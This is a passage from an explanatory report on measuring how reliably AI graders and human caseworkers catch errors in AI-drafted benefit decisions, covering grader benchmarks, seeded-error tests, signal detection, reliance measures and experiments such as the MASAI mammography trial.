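| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| None (exact repeat) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Rewritten so that the verdict should reverse | Not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no grader was uniformly reliable, which their results support well. They also conclude that layout changes reduced reliability more than paraphrases did in most of their tests, but this is less certain. On the essays, graders did about as badly when they rescored unchanged text, so much of the apparent layout effect may be ordinary inconsistency. The result in the last row is more worrying for a safety test. When the researchers rewrote answers about security misuse so that the correct verdict reversed, the graders gave the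 new verdict only half the time.

### Recognising a wrong answer

A wrong answer is hardest to spot when it reads as well as a right one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests graders on such cases. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, kept the questions it got both right and wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. The 350 pairs covered general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Graders saw each pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if their two judgments contradicted each other.

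GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one. A grader that flipped a new coin for each order would be right both times only 25% of the time, so the often repeated claim, based on these scores, that graders do barely better than a coin flip is a little harsh. It is also out of date, since an updated version of the paper reports 81% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

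Two other results from Tan and colleagues matter more for choosing a grader today. Models scored about as well at grading answers as at solving the problems themselves, which suggests that a grader will struggle with claims it couldn't decide correctly on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but only 45% on pairs of its own. Favouritism can't explain the difference, because Claude wrote both answers in each of the latter pairs. A model seems to have particular trouble recognising the mistakes it tends to make, which is another reason to choose a grader from a different model family.

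Newer graders still make mistakes on hard tasks. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests graders on AI agents' use of software tools, reports that six graders all reached 77% to 82% alignment on difficult tasks when they had no correct answer to consult. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

### The alternative annotator test

Human reviewers disagree with one another, so it's hard to say how closely an AI grader needs to agree with them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether a grader represents the rest of a human panel about as well as an individual member does.

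1. At least three reviewers judge the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 outputs, and the grader judges it too.
2. The researcher sets one reviewer aside and, for each output, compares how well the grader and that reviewer each agree with the rest of the panel.
3. The researcher calculates the share of outputs on which the grader did at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer did at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
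4. The grader wins against that reviewer if a significance test shows that its share is higher, or lower by less than a margin fixed in advance. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every reviewer, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin is widest for experts because replacing them saves the most money, but an office making a safety decision may reasonably want a narrower one.

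Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of human judgements, and on nine sets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a single task. The models judging images of skin lesions passed on colour but struggled with shape, so an office should test its grader separately on payment amounts, omissions and the clarity of refusal letters.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for panels in which different people review different outputs. It replaces one human verdict on each output with the grader's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 sets of judgements, graders passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 sets, but on several sets no model passed with the standard prompt. A pass means only that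 the grader's verdicts are consistent enough with the panel's, so a grader that shares the reviewers' blind spots can pass.

The test has a more serious weakness when errors are rare. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that when one verdict is very common, a grader that always gives it will pass. In the benefits office, a grader that approved every draft would tie with the reviewers on about 96% of them and pass easily. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the outputs so that each verdict counts equally. But if only four of 100 drafts are wrong, their formula gives an effective sample of about 15 drafts. The office would need many more wrong drafts for the result to mean much.

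### Correcting the error rate for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the office's grader scores all 50,000 drafts and flags 6% as wrong. Some flags are false alarms, and the grader has missed some wrong drafts. The flagged rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

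With an invented sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.97, the true rate of wrong drafts is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%, which is about 1,950 drafts. The grader flagged 1,560 of these and missed 390. It also flagged 1,440 correct drafts.

Such a grader could still be useful as a filter, the role Tallam recommends in the Hindustan Times. Caseworkers would read 3,000 flagged drafts instead of 50,000 and find most of the errors. They would also have to read a random sample of the drafts the grader passed, since 390 errors remain among them.

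The correction is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity is 0.98 instead of 0.97, the estimated true rate rises from 3.9% to 5.1% (0.04 / 0.78), or about 600 more wrong drafts a year. An error in sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 0.97, lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimate only to 4.5%.

At 95% confidence, estimating a specificity of 0.97 to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 drafts that reviewers have judged correct. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within ten points takes about 60 that they have judged wrong. If 4% of drafts are wrong, reviewers must read about 1,500 random drafts to find those 60, and the same sample will contain enough correct drafts for the specificity estimate.

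The corrected error rate would be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. If the office ignored the grader and counted the wrong drafts among those 1,500, its estimate would be accurate to within about 1.0 point. The correction saves work only if the office can reuse the two values on later batches without new labels. It can do that only while the software, the grader and the mix of claims stay the same.

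### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a general method for combining a few human labels with many machine labels. For an error rate, it works like this:

estimate = human error rate in the sample + weight × (flagged rate among all drafts − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random drafts and find 40 wrong (4.0%). The AI grader flags 6.2% of those drafts but 6.0% of all drafts, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many bad ones. Subtracting the full 0.2-point difference (a weight of 1) lowers the estimate to 3.8%. A grader that is too strict or too lenient does not bias the result, because its error appears in both flagged rates and cancels out. But the sample must be random and the reviewers' verdicts must be correct.

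The benefit depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match the reviewers'. For the invented grader with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.97, a weight of 1 makes the estimate barely more precise than the reviewers' count alone. The best weight is about one half, which makes an estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from about 1,600 without the grader. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.995, the same 1,000 labels would match more than 5,000.

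## Measuring how well reviewers catch the system's errors

Human reference judgements and AI graders both measure the software's drafts. An office that relies on caseworkers to stop wrong drafts also has to measure how many errors the caseworkers catch. Its ordinary records are little help, because the file looks the same whether the approved draft was right or wrong. The most direct method is to place some drafts that the office already knows to be wrong among the caseworkers' ordinary cases. These known mistakes are called seeded errors.

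### Running a seeded-error test

For the benefits office, whose figures are invented throughout, a test with 100 seeded errors could run as follows:

1. Collect 100 wrong drafts that the software really produced, with the correct decision for each.
2. Collect ordinary drafts and confirm against the human reference judgement that they are correct.
3. Mix the two at the frequency of live work. If 4% of drafts are wrong, 100 seeded errors need 2,400 correct drafts around them.
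4. Put the mixture into the normal queues of the staff who will do the job, with their usual screens, targets and time limits.
5. Record for each draft whether the caseworker objected, what she changed, and whether the final decision was right.
6. Intercept the test decisions before any of them reaches a claimant.

A log of past corrections is a convenient source of errors for step 1, but it contains only errors somebody noticed, so a test built from it will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A better source is the sample in which experienced caseworkers decided each claim from the file before opening the draft.

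The set also needs cases where the system left something out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test with only wrong figures would not show whether caseworkers notice a missing disability supplement. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and he does not know how closely his mix of errors resembles the errors in real papers. The benefits office can avoid both problems by counting how often caseworkers change something that was correct and by using real errors.

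The catch rate also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades its planted errors from subtle to blatant and reports detection by type of error. The strongest AI reviewers caught 57–73% of the subtle errors, and most systems did better as the errors became more obvious. An office could therefore raise its catch rate by planting blatant errors, so it should report results for each level of difficulty.

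Step 2 is tedious, but skipping it inflates the false override rate. About 96 of 2,400 unchecked drafts would be wrong. If the caseworkers corrected 70% of those, the office would record about 67 good corrections as wrongful changes. A false override rate of 2% would then appear to be 4.7%.

The realistic mixture in step 3 requires a lot of reviewing. For ten caseworkers to see ten seeded errors each, they would have to review 250 drafts each, or 2,500 in all. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong drafts would need only 200 in all. But people who find a mistake in every second draft soon start to expect one, and the rarity of errors can change how often reviewers notice them.

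Working conditions also affect how much people check. Gaube and colleagues point out that people struggle to stay vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. The test should therefore last for whole shifts and leave the targets in place. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a simple model of the trade-off between time spent checking and time lost to errors. A reviewer can look up each of nine figures in a draft, which takes three minutes per figure, and a missed mistake wastes ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27/600). An AI reviewer that knew the error rate usually checked either nothing or everything, and switched between the two near 4.5%. With one lookup it caught a third of the seeded errors, and with nine it caught them all.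 Caseworkers will not follow the arithmetic so closely, but a test that gives them unlimited time would not measure how well they catch errors in their actual job.

Caseworkers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which drafts are part of one. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among the ways to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. It also advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. The log matters in step 5 because a caseworker can edit a wrong draft without catching its error, for example by changing only the payment date when the seeded error is a missing supplement.

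### The residual error rate

The test yields a catch rate, *c*, and a false override rate, *f*. Together with the software's own error rate, *e*, they give the share of final decisions that are wrong:

residual error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the software's errors that survive review. The second part is the errors that reviewers introduce.

Suppose the caseworkers correct 70 of the 100 seeded errors and wrongly change 48 of the 2,400 correct drafts, so that *c* is 70% and *f* is 2%. Of the 2,000 wrong drafts in a year, they correct 1,400 and miss 600. They also spoil 960 of the 48,000 correct drafts. That makes 1,560 wrong decisions (3.1%), against 2,000 if the office sent out every draft unread. Review therefore prevents a net 440 wrong decisions, far fewer than the 1,400 it corrects. Even a 2% false override rate has a large effect because it applies to 24 times as many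 drafts as the catch rate does.

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce (*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*). In this office the break-even catch rate is 48% (0.96 × 0.02 / 0.04), and below that rate review increases the number of wrong decisions.

The break-even catch rate rises when the software improves. If the provider halves the error rate to 2%, the same caseworkers would correct 700 of 1,000 wrong drafts and spoil 980 of 49,000 correct ones. The office would end up with 1,280 wrong decisions, compared with 1,000 without review, and caseworkers would need to catch 98% of wrong drafts to break even. A deployer therefore cannot assume that review still helps after a software update.

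The formula holds only if reviewers correct every error they catch. In practice a caseworker may see that the income is wrong and then enter another wrong amount. If she corrects only 80% of the errors she notices, 1,840 decisions a year are wrong. If she corrects 60%, 2,120 are wrong, which is more than with no review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates food assistance payments in the United States at different correction rates. When people reviewed only the cases that AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. If an office records detection and correction separately, it can limit its count of caught errors to those where the final decision was right.

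### When severity changes the verdict

The office can weight errors by severity to compare the harm they do as well as how many there are. Suppose the 2,000 wrong drafts again consist of 100 wrongful refusals (critical) and 1,900 wrong payment dates (minor), and the office counts each critical error as 20 minor ones. The table compares two invented groups of caseworkers, both with a catch rate of 70% and a false override rate of 2%.

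| | Critical errors | Minor errors | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| Caseworkers who mainly notice wrong dates | 146 | 1,414 | 1,560 | 4,334 |
| Caseworkers who mainly notice wrongful refusals | 30 | 1,530 | 1,560 | 2,130 |

The caseworkers who mainly notice dates miss 50 of the critical errors and introduce 96 new ones, for example by refusing families who qualify. With these figures, their review reduces the number of errors but increases the total harm if a critical error does more harm than about 11 minor ones.

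The general rule is to multiply the break-even catch rate by the average harm of an introduced error divided by the average harm of a caught one. Review is worthwhile above a catch rate of 24% if introduced errors are half as harmful as caught ones, and above 96% if they are twice as harmful. The office should therefore record the severity of wrongful changes as carefully as that of missed errors, and set the severity weights before it sees the results.

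### What 100 seeded errors can establish

If caseworkers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be between about 60% and 78%, at 95% confidence, so they would miss between 440 and 800 wrong drafts a year. The 48 wrongful changes among 2,400 correct drafts put the false override rate between about 1.5% and 2.6%, or 720 to 1,250 new errors a year. The false override rate has a much narrower range in percentage points, but it adds more uncertainty to the number of wrong decisions. If both rates were at the bad end of their ranges, review would add slightly more errors than it removed. That combination is unlikely, but a manager who sees only the 70% would not know how small the net benefit could be.

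These ranges also treat every result as independent. If two of ten caseworkers approve almost everything, the errors they miss reflect those two people more than the office, so the true uncertainty is wider. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single errors to calculate its intervals, and the office could resample whole caseworkers. The office should not rank individuals on ten seeded errors each, because a caseworker who catches seven could have a true catch rate as low as 40% or as high as 89%.

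### Sensitivity and willingness to intervene

A low catch rate can mean that caseworkers cannot tell wrong drafts from correct ones, or that they notice something odd and let it pass. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate the two. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

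In the theory's simplest form, every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the caseworker. Wrong drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She intervenes when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also spoils more correct drafts. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong drafts and for correct ones, in standard deviations:

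d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the benefits office this gives 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.6. A reviewer who could not tell wrong drafts from correct ones would score 0.

The next table keeps sensitivity at 2.6 and changes only the willingness to intervene.

| Willingness to intervene | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions a year |
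|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 |
| As in the test | 70% | 2% | 600 | 960 | 1,560 |
| High | 82% | 5% | 360 | 2,400 | 2,760 |

A manager who sees the 70% and tells staff to be more suspicious could push them from the middle row to the bottom one. They would then catch 240 more errors a year but introduce 1,440 more, which is worthwhile only if the errors they catch are on average more than six times as harmful as those they introduce. The reluctant caseworkers leave the fewest errors in total, because correct drafts are much more common than wrong ones.

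To raise the catch rate without causing more wrongful changes, the office has to improve sensitivity, for instance by showing the payslips next to the draft or training staff on the rules they often misread. A second test can then show whether *d′* rose or staff only became more willing to intervene. The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong drafts, and the office can't check this from a single pair of rates.

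### Why override rates, approval times and trust mislead

Seeded-error tests cost money, so offices are tempted to use figures that their software already collects. One is the **override rate**, the share of all drafts that reviewers change, which doesn't show how many errors they catch. In the invented office it is 4.7%, or 2,360 drafts a year. That is close to the 4% of drafts that are wrong, but only 1,400 of the changes are corrections, and the other 960 make correct drafts wrong. Caseworkers who catch 95% of errors could make the same number of changes and leave 560 wrong decisions, while caseworkers who catch 30% could leave 3,160. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since the software may have improved or the staff may have stopped reading the drafts.

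The share of decisions that agree with the AI has the same defect. Campagner et al. (2026) applied several measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' agreement with the AI reached 81%, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

**Approval time** can show that a reviewer has not read a file, as when a caseworker approves 12 pages in four seconds. A long approval time shows very little, because the caseworker may have been studying the payslips or answering the telephone. Slower work also does not guarantee independent judgement, as the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed.

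**Self-reported trust** is an attitude measured by questionnaire, and an office cannot calculate a catch rate from it. Lee (2026) notes in *From Accuracy to Readiness* that people under time pressure may follow a system they say they distrust, while others report high trust and ignore its advice in critical cases. However, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that participants' attitude towards AI was the strongest predictor of their performance, and that sceptics detected errors more reliably. This is a good reason to include both sceptics and enthusiasts in a test.

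All of these figures are useful for deciding where to look. For example, a sudden drop in overrides on Friday afternoons would justify seeding some errors then.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

A caseworker may miss an error because the draft misled her or because she would have made the same mistake alone, and the catch rate does not distinguish between the two. To separate these causes, researchers ask people to decide twice, once before they see the AI's answer and once after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that this two-stage design has become standard in recent studies because many of the measures need the person's first decision.

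Suppose caseworkers decide 200 invented claims in this way. In the last row of the table, they and the software make the same mistake.

| First decision | AI draft | Claims | Right after seeing the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | 21 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 0 |

**Relative AI reliance** (RAIR) is how often the caseworker adopts the software's advice when her first decision was wrong and the advice is correct. She did so on 24 of 30 such claims, or 80%. Its counterpart is how often she keeps her first decision when it was right and the advice is wrong, which she did on 21 of 28 claims, or 75%. **Accuracy with initial disagreement** combines the two. It is the share of claims she ended up getting right among those on which she and the software first disagreed, here 45 of 58, or 78%.

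**Weight of advice** is used when the answer is an amount. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. A caseworker who first awards 400 a month, sees a draft of 500 and settles on 475 has given the draft a weight of 0.75. A weight that high is good only if the draft is correct, so the office should calculate it separately for correct and wrong drafts.

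The caseworkers missed 19 of the 40 wrong drafts. On seven they had been right until they saw the draft, so the office might show the draft later or make the evidence more prominent. On the other 12 they had already made the same mistake themselves, and changing the screen would do little to prevent that. These figures help explain why caseworkers miss errors, but they should not replace the catch rate from the seeded-error test, because the session contains far more wrong drafts than ordinary work and a caseworker who has already decided a claim may check the draft more carefully than one who begins with it.

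Lee arranges such measures in four families, each of which answers a different question:

| Question | Family | Examples | In the invented session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Outcome | Gain over the person alone and the AI alone; avoidable errors, where either was right but the final decision was wrong | 87.5% right, against 79% and 80% alone; 6.5% avoidable errors |
| How did people use the AI? | Reliance and interaction | Accepting wrong advice; changing from right to wrong; timing of overrides | Accepted 19 of 40 wrong drafts |
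| What went wrong? | Safety and harm | Harm due to AI; near-misses; failures to escalate a case when the rules require it | Seven right decisions became wrong |
| What changed over time? | Learning and readiness | Match between confidence and correctness; whether skills last and transfer to a new version | Needs further sessions |

The taxonomy is a useful checklist, particularly for the last two families, which a single seeded-error test largely ignores. The individual formulas need more care:

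- Lee's rate of rejecting wrong advice counts any departure from a wrong draft, even if the caseworker's own answer is also wrong. It equals the catch rate only if she corrects everything she rejects.
- "Changed-to-wrong" and "AI-harm" are in different families, but their formulas always give the same number. Both count every change from right to wrong, whether or not the AI caused it.
- The reliance slope is the rate of accepting correct advice minus the rate of accepting wrong advice. For the caseworkers with low, tested and high willingness to intervene, it would be about 0.50, 0.68 and 0.77. It therefore ranks highest the group that leaves the most wrong decisions.
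- The calibration gap averages the distance between a person's stated confidence and the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always says she is 70% sure has a gap of 0.42. If she always claimed to be certain, her gap would improve to 0.30. Comparing average confidence with the share of right answers avoids rewarding overconfidence.

Lee presents the taxonomy as a starting point that still needs validation in each field. Lee does not specify when a user counts as ready to work with AI, so the deployer has to set that standard.

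### Cases with no agreed right answer

A seeded error has to be an error by some standard. Regulations supply the standard for a payment amount, but the office has to choose one for fairness. Langer and colleagues, in their work on signal detection, say this choice must be made before measuring how well people detect unfairness. In their paper on compliance tests, Langer and colleagues add that the definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

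Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 claims, and 900 claimants in group A and 600 in group B are eligible. In both groups, the software wrongly refuses 5% of eligible claimants and correctly refuses 90% of ineligible ones. An eligible person runs the same risk of refusal in either group, but a refusal is more likely to be wrong in group A, where 45 of 135 refusals are wrong (33%), than in group B, where 30 of 390 are wrong (8%). A reviewer who believes that a refusal should be equally reliable for everyone would object, and one who looks at the risk to eligible claimants would not, though neither has missed an error.

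Once the office has chosen a standard, it can seed violations of it. It might decide that two claimants whose files differ only in nationality must receive the same draft, and then insert pairs in which the software requests extra documents only from the foreign claimant. A caseworker who sees only one file of the pair cannot notice the difference. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, where someone examines many decisions together. The office could also use a monitor that alerts the reviewer to outputs that may be unfair. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that such alerts could help people judge when to rely on a system and when to reject its output. A test with such a monitor measures how well reviewers respond to violations of the standard built into the monitor, and they may still overlook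 other kinds of unfairness.

The office should leave cases out of the catch rate when qualified reviewers can reasonably disagree about them, for example over the tone of a refusal letter, because there is no agreed error to catch.

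## What experiments show about human reviewers

Experiments on other reviewers can give an office a rough idea of what to expect before it tests its own caseworkers. The results vary widely with the task, and many of the best-known experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with its help. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers. Most tasks asked them to choose among fixed options, and in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Few of the systems were generative AI.

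Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the data.

Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means people with AI did better than the comparison.

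| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For generative AI, the second finding is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI alone, and its authors checked their automated pipeline on just 30 papers at each stage. Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average can be used to predict what will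 happen in a particular office.

The institution's alternatives determine which comparison matters. If caseworkers now decide every claim without AI, then it is an improvement if caseworkers reviewing AI drafts do better than caseworkers working alone. If they do worse than the AI alone, that matters only if the office could lawfully and safely send out drafts that nobody has read.

In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine diagnosed written cases with either GPT-4 or conventional resources only. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it must have left a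 lot of good advice unused. A later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks did find a modest improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

None of these averages shows how many of the AI's errors people caught. To find that out, researchers have to control when the AI is wrong.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically, and all could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

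The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% when ChatGPT's recommendations were error-free and 73.3% when three of the six contained errors. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because this gap is averaged over all six cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each flawed case if the three unaltered recommendations did not lower their scores. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so most of those assigned flawed recommendations were exposed to the errors even though using it was optional.

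The trial was small and gave every physician access to ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In the food assistance experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, which included a group without suggestions, a wrong suggestion roughly halved the share of correct answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked unaided. The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

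Reviewers can also defer to an AI when it leaves something out. Sánchez reports that readers of medical images did much worse when the AI had missed a cancer. In the benefits office, a caseworker might likewise be less likely to look for a disability supplement if the draft leaves it out.

### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, an early study of pretrial decisions, as evidence that human oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases. A much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated.

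*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) began with 528 members of the public acting as applicants. They did timed addition and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train random forests, which are fairly simple machine-learning models built from many decision trees. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used them and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

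In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either the generic or the fair system, with an explanation of how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told those who saw the generic system's grades that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

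The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI system as the fair one. They favoured women when they decided without AI, showed no gender bias with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic system. They also favoured German applicants without AI, and the fair system did not remove that preference.

The professionals often went against the system. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the system would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. An office that checked only how often its staff overrode the system would have concluded that they were judging independently, even though the system was changing whom they discriminated against.

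The experiment is weaker evidence of how well people can detect discrimination when that is their job, because the professionals' pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed and nothing rewarded them for fairness. In later interviews, though, 13 participants said that at work they also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

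### Rare errors and growing reliance

In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. Errors are usually much rarer in live work, and that rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it mainly from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered image. An airport screener who has seen a thousand harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless too, so she needs stronger evidence before she stops it and tends to give up the search sooner.

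Signal detection theory shows how much difference the first of these changes can make. Suppose the caseworkers in the invented benefits office keep the sensitivity of 2.6 that they showed in the seeded-error test, and intervene at the level of suspicion that leaves the fewest wrong decisions. Measured in standard deviations above the average suspicion that a correct draft arouses, that level is

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e) / d′

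where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong. The rarer the errors, the higher the threshold.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 4% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.1% |

People who learn that most drafts are fine tend to shift their judgments in the direction this calculation implies, even though no caseworker does the calculation. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors in a training exercise where half the drafts are wrong could therefore catch about 50% of them in her actual work, without having lost any skill.

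A high threshold for changing a draft makes sense if every wrong decision does the same harm. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful change, the office's best threshold is lower, and its caseworkers should catch about 83% of the errors while wrongly changing 5% of the correct drafts. Staff who adjust only to how often errors occur will miss too many of the serious ones.

The calculation also assumes that caseworkers check every draft equally carefully. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua that suggests otherwise. Recruiters assessed résumés with good AI support, poor AI support or none. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and were less accurate than those with the poorer AI. They also did not improve with practice, while the recruiters with the poorer AI became better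 at working with it.

Reliance can build up in a single person too. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot then gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. The 2026 article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But if the pattern holds for caseworkers, a test in the first week after launch would overstate their later catch rate, and the office should repeat it after several months of mostly correct drafts.

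Long use may also weaken the skills needed when the AI is unavailable. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study only compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. An office that relies on handover should still test its caseworkers' unaided work from time to time.

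### Radiologists and AI in the MASAI trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this double reading with a process in which software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

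The software was Transpara 1.7, an image-recognition system, not a language model. It gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings on the image for the radiologists.

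The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between scheduled screenings. Detecting more cancers would not prove that the new process was safe, because it might also miss more of the dangerous ones. The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the new process was worse than the present one by no more than a margin fixed in advance, which they set at 20%.

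Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table also includes the detection rate from an earlier analysis, and all the figures are as Sánchez reports them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
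| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

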